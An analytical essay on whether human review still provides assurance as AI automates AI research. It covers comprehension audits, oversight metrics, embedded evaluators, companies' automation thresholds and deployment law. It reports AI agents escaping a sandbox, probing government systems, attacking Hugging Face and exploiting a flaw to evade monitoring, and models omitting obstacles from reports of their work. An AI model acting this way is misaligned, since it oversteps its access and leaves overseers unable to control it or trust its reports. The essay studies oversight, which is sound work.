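A good test result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have failed, and someone needs a sound reason to believe that. The middle option therefore doesn't let people skip the theory and see what works, which is its apparent advantage. Once people can explain why the AI researcher, its environment and the tests will together expose any unsafe model, they have in effect designed a safety method themselves, and AI has only filled in the details. That makes the middle option the same as the first.

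The essay gives reasons why such an explanation would be hard to produce. Each step in a long piece of work might look safe even though the whole is not. A model might know of a flaw in an argument without being able to show it to a person. People might also make the same mistake every time, so asking them again in different words would not expose it.

The argument is strongest for decisions to approve, because a person can reject a model based on a single test that AI ran but needs a much fuller case to approve one. When OpenAI's agents found a way out of a sandbox, staff could confirm it by repeating the steps, without understanding how the agents worked. OpenAI also concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. That is reassuring only if the agents searched thoroughly and reported what they found.

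Outside reviewers have found weaknesses of this kind at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, ran a pilot review of the company's internal system earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents evade monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

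The essay's conclusion assumes that people want as much confidence in AI-written methods as in their own, but a company under pressure might settle for less. The essay also sets aside a fourth arrangement, in which people trust AI systems' own judgments about whether they are right. If that trust were ever justified, people would no longer have to supply the argument, so the essay doesn't establish that assurance must always be human work.

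One reader of the essay asked why the third option doesn't fail as well, since people who check an AI system's reasoning also need grounds to think they would spot a bad argument. This seems right, because the third option shifts the difficulty to following the work, which the essay accepts may be hard for people.

The hypothetical laboratory is closest to the middle option. Its AI systems invent the training methods, and its people look at how the resulting models perform. If those people can't explain why the tests would catch a dangerous model, their approval adds little beyond the fact that the model passed.

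### Approval with and without understanding

In 2024 an international group of scientists agreed that an AI system should not copy itself or increase its own abilities without people's explicit permission and help. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear", and advised developers not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a strong justification. A company whose staff approve a model after reading an AI system's summary of the evidence could follow the 2024 principle and still ignore this advice.

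The number of approvals is a poor guide to how much attention people pay. In Anthropic's study of its coding tool, Claude Code, reposted by CFA UK, new users let the tool act without asking in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. Instead of approving each action, they stepped in when something looked wrong, which may be better supervision than clicking "yes" out of habit.

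In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose a way to check whether people understand what they approve. They argue that approval of AI-written work means nothing without that understanding. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore".

Under the proposal, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a model learns, and study it before notifying the researchers responsible. They then question the researchers at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles a thesis defence. The researchers may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one researcher has to give an adequate account of each important topic.

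How much the audit requires researchers to understand depends on the topic. They need a deep understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process behind the work, but only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. The requirement is lowest for a model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, where they need to know no more than the field as a whole does.

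Each audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure blocks the release of any system that depends on the work, including internal release, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a fraction f of the work would fail an audit, n random audits have a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of finding at least one failure, provided the failures are independent. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, 17 audits have about a 58 per cent chance, and auditors would need 90 to reach 99 per cent. Random audits are therefore much better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding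 than at finding a single team that no longer understands its own work.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield support their case with data from 224 open-source organisations, where they counted the comments human reviewers left per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for changes without such signs.

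The total number of comments people wrote may not have fallen. Regular contributors who used AI typically submitted about three times as much code as in early 2024. At 36 per cent of the old rate per line, human reviewers would have left about 9 per cent more comments on that code than before. The calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers spread roughly the same amount of attention over far more code.

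The data have other weaknesses as evidence about understanding. Reviewers may comment less because the code is cleaner or because automated tools now catch the small errors. A reviewer can also understand a change and have nothing to say about it. The researchers could identify only AI use that left a trace, so some changes in their comparison group probably came from AI too. The paper also acknowledges that open-source projects differ from frontier laboratories.

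Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier laboratory. The authors suggest a pilot without binding consequences.

The proposal also concerns the people who do research, and the officials who approve models may need different knowledge. A team could pass by explaining its training method in detail without knowing whether the model was safe to release. An executive who couldn't read the code could still reject a model because it lied to users in testing. The claim that approval means nothing without comprehension is therefore too strong when the decision is to reject a model. It is more convincing when the decision is to release one, because approval then rests on a belief about what the tests would have caught, as emerged from "Automation collapse".

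In a more useful audit of the hypothetical laboratory, the approvers would have to explain which tests could have changed their minds, what those tests might miss, and why they trusted the systems that ran them.

### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow this gap by freeing researchers to supervise, but it can also widen it by producing more work to check or by making each decision more consequential, as when the next model is a much larger jump than the last.

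Five of the measures the paper proposes bear on whether human review adds anything. Some of the limitations in the table come from the paper, and others are inferences about how each measure would apply to approving models.

| Measure | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often the company's oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research | Does not show whether a system would try this without instructions |
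| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff accounts of AI's role in choices about research, training and deployment | Staff may not know how far AI shaped the evidence they saw |
| Retrospectives | How many AI outputs had defects, by the level of oversight they received | People may check the riskiest work most closely, which would hide the benefit of checking |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Counts only the attempts that someone detects |
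| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Shows the rule, not the quality of the approval |

The figures in the 100-fault example were invented, but red-teaming could supply real ones. A laboratory could plant known faults and record which ones the AI tester, the second model and the human reviewer each missed. Human review would be adding something if the reviewer caught faults that both models missed, and if there were no such faults, the laboratory would have reason to doubt that the review was more than a formality.

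Retrospectives would use real defects instead of planted ones, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect them to take the most effort of the oversight measures. Surveys and permission lists are easier to start with. A company could publish its permission list now, which would at least show outsiders which decisions it still reserves for people.

### When people stopped something

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that show people acting on evidence. One was to pause training of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing incidents from the summer. In one, its agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. In another, they took public information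 from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

OpenAI's later account links the pause to a different event, in which the research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. In both accounts, the evidence was something models had done, not a borderline test score that someone had to interpret.

Ending the pause took more judgement. Condon quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition with no fixed threshold. The company resumed training on 1 October, after it had cut off internet access and repaired the weaknesses that its AI agents found. People set the condition and decided when the company had met it, but AI produced an important part of the evidence.

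The other decision was to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests found it less honest with users about its work than its predecessor, among other faults. Press reports attribute both decisions to OpenAI. Saachi Jain explained the cancellation for the company, but that doesn't mean she made the decision.

Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted. The new model tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which seems similar to one of the faults that had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have had good reason to release it anyway, since it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse. OpenAI also said it was investigating the omissions.

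The two decisions show that approval at OpenAI is not automatic, because a fault in how a model reports its work could contribute to one refusal but not prevent the next release. It is harder to tell whether the reviewers weighed the fault carefully the second time or had become more tolerant of it. An outsider would need to know what they thought had changed.

MINT Research reports that Anthropic also paused high-risk evaluations and training environments after its models broke into outside systems during security evaluations. The company blamed a containment failure, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and reckless pursuit of a narrow goal.

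These cases are good evidence that people at both companies can still say no, even when refusing has drawbacks. They are weaker evidence that human reviewers catch what automated evaluation misses, since each refusal followed an incident or a test result that an AI reviewer might also have acted on. Stronger evidence would be a case where a person refused even though the automated results looked fine, for a reason that later proved sound.

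### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders might supply some of the independence that related models and busy staff lack. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing the final model shortly before release is too late, because a misaligned model could already have caused harm inside the company developing it or tried to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, which an outsider can't judge from the model alone. Apollo, an evaluation company, has an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack on Hugging Face, which arose long before any final test, supports its point about timing.

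Anthropic's first choice for the role was Accenture, a consultancy that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. It also notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such arrangements, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

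The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had begun to give a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

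METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators work under more restrictive terms. SecureBio, for example, carries out narrower reviews and needs permission to publish.

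How Anthropic applies those exceptions matters a great deal, because it redacted much of METR's October assessment of research acceleration. But even a heavily redacted report can be useful if METR is free to say it disagrees with the company.

OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, followed on 16 November. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI instead presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

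An embedded evaluator that examines the original evidence, not just the company's summaries, is in the position of the person in the third row of the table of 100 faults. It may also notice that staff have stopped examining what they approve. But METR's reported terms cover access and publication, not the power to halt training or release. If METR concluded that a model was unsafe, it could tell the public, but Anthropic would still decide what to do.

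## When companies, forecasters and regulators would call research automated

AI companies usually decide for themselves whether their research counts as automated. They announce their own milestones, and they determine under their safety policies whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. Few of these milestones and thresholds mention safety review or release approval, so whether the hypothetical laboratory meets them depends on phrases such as "under human supervision" and "able to".

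### OpenAI's intern and researcher

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision" to make progress on deep learning and alignment. People still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and OpenAI could meet its definition of the researcher in 2028 with people still making those decisions.

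OpenAI's description of its 2028 goal changed between October 2025 and June 2026. When OpenAI announced the goal in October 2025, Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, spoke of "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Plan*. The Decoder reported the target as a fully autonomous researcher. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, expected only that AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, "in tandem with our own researchers". They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder, in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether OpenAI's reasons were technical or social.

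OpenAI kept the same date in every version of the goal, but a less independent system could meet the later versions. Someone who tracked only the date would think the company's forecast had not changed.

OpenAI's announcement about the intern raised a similar problem. The company relied on its own measurements, and people had still intervened in over half of its agents' longer successful tasks. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave a 43 per cent chance that the announcement met a stricter milestone requiring an "autonomous" system. The announcement had already happened, so most of the uncertainty was about what "autonomous" meant.

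### Jack Clark's forecast

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI in May 2026 that the chance of AI research and development being automated is about 30 per cent for 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

He calls this "no-human-involved AI R&D" and defines it by what a model can do, though the name sounds like a description of how a company works. In one place, it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and in another, a frontier model "able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". A company could have such a model and still have people test every successor.

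Clark's main doubt is whether AI is creative enough. He thinks AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that research also needs some unconventional ideas, which AI has yet to produce in a major way. If his forecast fails by the end of 2028, he expects to conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. A safety committee keeping its veto would be a strange reason to conclude that, so he probably doesn't count human approval against automation.

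### Thresholds in the safety policies

Companies' safety policies also contain thresholds for automated research, and crossing one is supposed to have consequences.

| Threshold | What it depends on | Who determines it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Ability, within a cost limit | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Goals for security, monitoring and reporting; outside review in some cases |
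| Anthropic, acceleration | Observed or expected pace of progress | The same two people | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Effect on researchers' work | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Ability, or measured pace | The same | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability, at comparable cost | Google's own governance bodies | Stronger security, and a safety case for large-scale internal use |
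| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Actual use and its effect on pace | The same | The same kinds of measure |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) has two tests for automated AI research. A model passes the substitution test if it could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The acceleration test is met only if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be, and twice as fast as in the best extended period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and likely that progress will accelerate further.

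Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. A laboratory at double the pace would therefore achieve a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a single year. Doubling the amount of work researchers do would not necessarily double the pace, and Anthropic (2026) revised the policy in April after readers found the earlier wording unclear on this point.

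Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap if it crosses its threshold, but it does not have to stop, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version of the company's policy by the research organisation GovAI. The goals include more ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development.

OpenAI sets more severe consequences. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework rates a model High if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". If a model reaches the Critical level, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D", the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

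In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generation's worth of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Much of the framework dates back to 2023, and OpenAI began revising it in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

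The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for automation and acceleration. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. FutureSearch reports that Google did not list its Gemini 4 Argon model as having reached either level.

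### The hypothetical laboratory under each wording

The table treats each company's wording as if it applied to the hypothetical laboratory, where people still do the safety testing, review and approval.

| Wording | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Reached | "under human direction" |
| OpenAI's AI researcher | Reached | "under human supervision" |
| Clark's name for the milestone | Undetermined | "no-human-involved" |
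| Clark's definition | Reached | "able to autonomously train a successor" |
| Anthropic, substitution | Undetermined | "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Undetermined | "double the rate of progress" |
| OpenAI, High | Reached | "research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI, Critical by ability | Undetermined | "superhuman" |
| OpenAI, Critical by pace | Undetermined | "1/5th the wall-clock time" |
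| Google DeepMind, automation | Reached, if the cost is comparable | Covers only teams that improve AI capabilities |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Undetermined | Requires substantially faster progress |

OpenAI's automated researcher milestone also requires its AI systems to do some alignment research. AI systems could take over all the algorithmic work without being better at it than the best people, so doing so would not determine whether they meet OpenAI's ability test for Critical.

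Anthropic's substitution test defines the work by job title. If the people who test for dangerous capabilities are Research Scientists or Research Engineers, AI must be able to replace them too, but it need not be able to replace an executive who approves a release. The boundary of research and development then falls between evaluation and approval, which neither the inside nor the outside view suggests. The test requires only that AI be able to do the testers' work as well as they do, so a laboratory could pass while still employing them.

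The results of the pace tests depend on how long human review delays research. The next table uses the earlier hypothetical 100-day cycle, in which AI does algorithmic work ten times as fast. It assumes that a cycle normally took 100 days before automation, every cycle brings the same improvement, and the faster pace lasts.

| Arrangement | Length of cycle | Speed-up | Twice as fast? | Five times as fast? |
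|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full human review | 28 days | 3.6 times | Yes | No |
| Two-day check, with full review in parallel | 10 days | 10 times | Yes | Yes |
| Full review, and a 30-day training run that AI cannot shorten | 55 days | 1.8 times | No | No |
| Two-day check, with the same training run | 37 days | 2.7 times | Yes | No |

With the 30-day training run, the laboratory falls just short of doubling its pace under full review but more than doubles it if most of the review moves outside the loop, even though its AI is equally capable in both cases. Twenty days of human review and approval in every cycle also keep the speed-up below five times, so a laboratory could stay below the threshold in OpenAI's pace test as long as it kept that review in every cycle.

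This result makes sense if the danger is that new capabilities appear faster than people can examine them, because the review slows their arrival. It would be misleading as a measure of what the AI can do.

### How the same expectations produce different dates

Two forecasters can expect the same events and still report different dates for automated research. Suppose both expect AI to do all algorithmic work in 2028, to become as good as people at testing and safety review in 2030, and to work without any human approval from 2033. A forecaster who leaves evaluation and approval out of research and development will say 2028. One who includes them will say 2030 if "full automation" means that the work no longer needs people, or 2033 if it means that no person takes part.

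The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose both forecasters give a 60 per cent chance that AI will do all algorithmic work by the end of 2028. If it does, they think there is a 50 per cent chance that it could also do the evaluation by then, and a 20 per cent chance that the company has stopped requiring human approval. Their answer to "Will AI research be fully automated by the end of 2028?" could then be 60, 30 or 12 per cent, depending on the definition. A survey that averaged these three answers would report 34 per cent, which is not their estimate under any of the definitions.

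Forecasts can also differ because some are about whether a company will declare a threshold crossed. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 31 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its research thresholds by the end of 2027. That estimate depends on both how capable Google's models become and whether Google would disclose a crossing. A forecaster who expected faster progress but less openness could give the same figure.

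Forecasters could avoid much of this by giving separate estimates for the algorithmic work, the evaluation and the removal of human approval. The test based on whether removing people would slow research by 25 per cent is more precise than a phrase like "fully automated", but it too needs a rule for what happens to approvals once those people are removed.

### METR's review and the danger of a late trigger

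In May 2026, METR published a review of the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It had doubts about the staff survey's size, framing and questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other evidence that might give earlier warning. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

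METR's objection that research could speed up a great deal before full automation matters more for the choice of definition. In the 28-day cycle, progress is 3.6 times as fast while people still do all the evaluation and approval. If "full automation" includes those steps, a company that waited for it before strengthening its safeguards could make more than three and a half years' normal progress in one year.

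OpenAI's pace test adds a further delay, because the faster pace has to last several months. In OpenAI's example, a generation of improvement takes four weeks, compared with about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means 16 weeks, the laboratory will have gone through four generations before it meets the test. At the 2024 pace, four generations would have taken about a year and a half. OpenAI calls the test a "lagging indicator".

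The ability test is meant to give earlier warning, but it is vague. AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, and the essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from AI of that kind. It also points out that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards it would need at the Critical level.

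A late trigger matters more if each generation can pass faults to the next. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9 per cent accurate. If the errors compound, its accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and about 60 per cent after 500. Over the four generations in OpenAI's example, it would still be 99.6 per cent accurate, so the delay would do little harm. But a technique that started at 95 per cent would fall to about 81 per cent. The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way, though human review is meant to do so.

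Serious incidents can also happen well before research is fully automated. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about two months before the company claimed to have even an automated research intern. A threshold for automated research, however well worded, would not have prevented the attack.

Anthropic's acceleration test answers part of METR's objection, because it doesn't require AI to take over all the work. It also lets the company act when it expects the pace to double, before it has measured a doubling. But a company may not know whether it has reached the threshold. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times that of an earlier period, a range that extends well below and well above a doubling, and it used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy.

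A lower threshold might give more warning, and Anthropic used to have one. From March 2025, its policy set this threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But the company said that ruling out this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

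Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The July version has no threshold for entry-level research. The nearest equivalent covers AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, whether or not they have automated anyone's job. Anthropic suggests in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards. A false alarm would then be less disruptive, but entry-level ability would still be hard to measure.

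OpenAI's proposal for common industry limits does not depend on deciding whether research is automated. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. It suggests judging when a model has reached a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A laboratory could not change a model's perplexity by reorganising who approves its models. But OpenAI has not said where the limit would be or how a company would pass the check.

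### What the law counts as deployment

A model that only its developer uses may not count as deployed in law, although companies often call such use "internal deployment". Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff doesn't count.

Californian law still requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The framework must also describe how they review these risks before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. Normally every three months, developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use. None of these duties depends on whether AI has fully automated research, so the hypothetical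 laboratory could not avoid them by keeping a human approver.

New York's legislature defined "deploy" differently in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. The definition included using a model as well as supplying it to others, with exceptions for activities such as training and evaluation. When the governor signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

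In the European Union, a company's main duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the market. The AI Act's recitals, which guide how courts interpret it, indicate that a model used purely for internal processes may not count as placed on the market, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers can argue about whether building the next commercial model is "essential". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, the 2025 analysis, sets out arguments on both sides.

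The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about automated research. Companies can use the voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to assess the risk of losing control of a model, including through AI that creates or improves other AI on its own. They should consider whether a model can automate AI research, and tell the EU's AI Office how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. These provisions also apply before research is fully automated.

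The hypothetical laboratory has to meet the Act's requirements for any model it releases in the EU, but it can argue that they don't apply to its best model if it keeps that model internal, even if the model is doing all its research. Public release can therefore matter more under EU law than it does to the research loop.

The wording of a company's own policy can matter in law too, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But companies can keep their legal commitments separate from their broader safety policies. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as California's in separate documents, and OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that takes account of legal requirements and guidance from bodies including the European Commission. A regulator therefore can't necessarily enforce a threshold for automated research set in a voluntary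 policy.

### Reasons to declare a milestone early or late

Announcing a research milestone can bring a company prestige. When OpenAI published its September post, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) joked that it was "RSI day at OpenAI" and wrote of recursive self-improvement (RSI), "I think it's their new AGI". OpenAI had set a public deadline of September 2026 for the research intern, and declared success that month based on its own measurements.

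OpenAI's claim could still be true. Fortune (2026) called its post an "unusually granular picture" of how far the company had automated its research, and the post included figures on how often people still had to help. OpenAI also wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Having to report the same measures every year would make it harder for companies to choose a flattering definition when a deadline approached.

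Companies have the opposite incentive when crossing a threshold would create new duties. In 2028 OpenAI could announce an automated AI researcher while maintaining that it had not reached "fully automated AI R&D", because people still supervised the work. Both statements could be true. OpenAI's framework defines the Critical level by a superhuman agent or a fivefold increase in pace, and the automated researcher could meet the company's goal without passing either test. But human supervision alone would not justify the second statement, because neither test requires people to be absent.

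Anthropic's reporting rules leave more room for such an argument. Its regular risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". A company with this rule could keep one person's signature in the process and say that its research was not fully autonomous. The loophole is limited, because Anthropic must also report on an internal model if it determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those it has already covered. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has exploited the loophole.

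Anthropic also has a reason to decide that a model falls short of its research threshold. Its policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version omits important information. This requirement does not apply if the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer conclude that no model has crossed the threshold.

There are some checks on this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review anyway. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also sometimes accepts outside scrutiny when it doesn't have to, as it did with METR's reviews.

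OpenAI published the definition of its Critical cyber threshold, but it also decided how to apply it, and outsiders can dispute that judgement. After the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the attack didn't cross the line into Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about "how this threshold works" (Fortune, 2026). One possible explanation, reported in the same article, is that the threshold might require the model to find a more severe kind of flaw.

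On 1 September, OpenAI designated a different model, Astra, as its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold even when that brings burdensome requirements, since OpenAI had already delayed research to meet the new security requirements. But OpenAI also released Astra that month, with stronger safeguards. A company may be more willing to admit that a model has crossed a threshold if it already has a way to release it.

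OpenAI would probably find it harder to make the same admission about automated research. Unless it had already specified adequate safeguards, reaching the Critical level for self-improvement would require it to stop developing the systems that were speeding up its work. Outsiders also had less opportunity to challenge its judgement. According to the critical essay on OpenAI's threshold, the system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber capabilities, but none for self-improvement.
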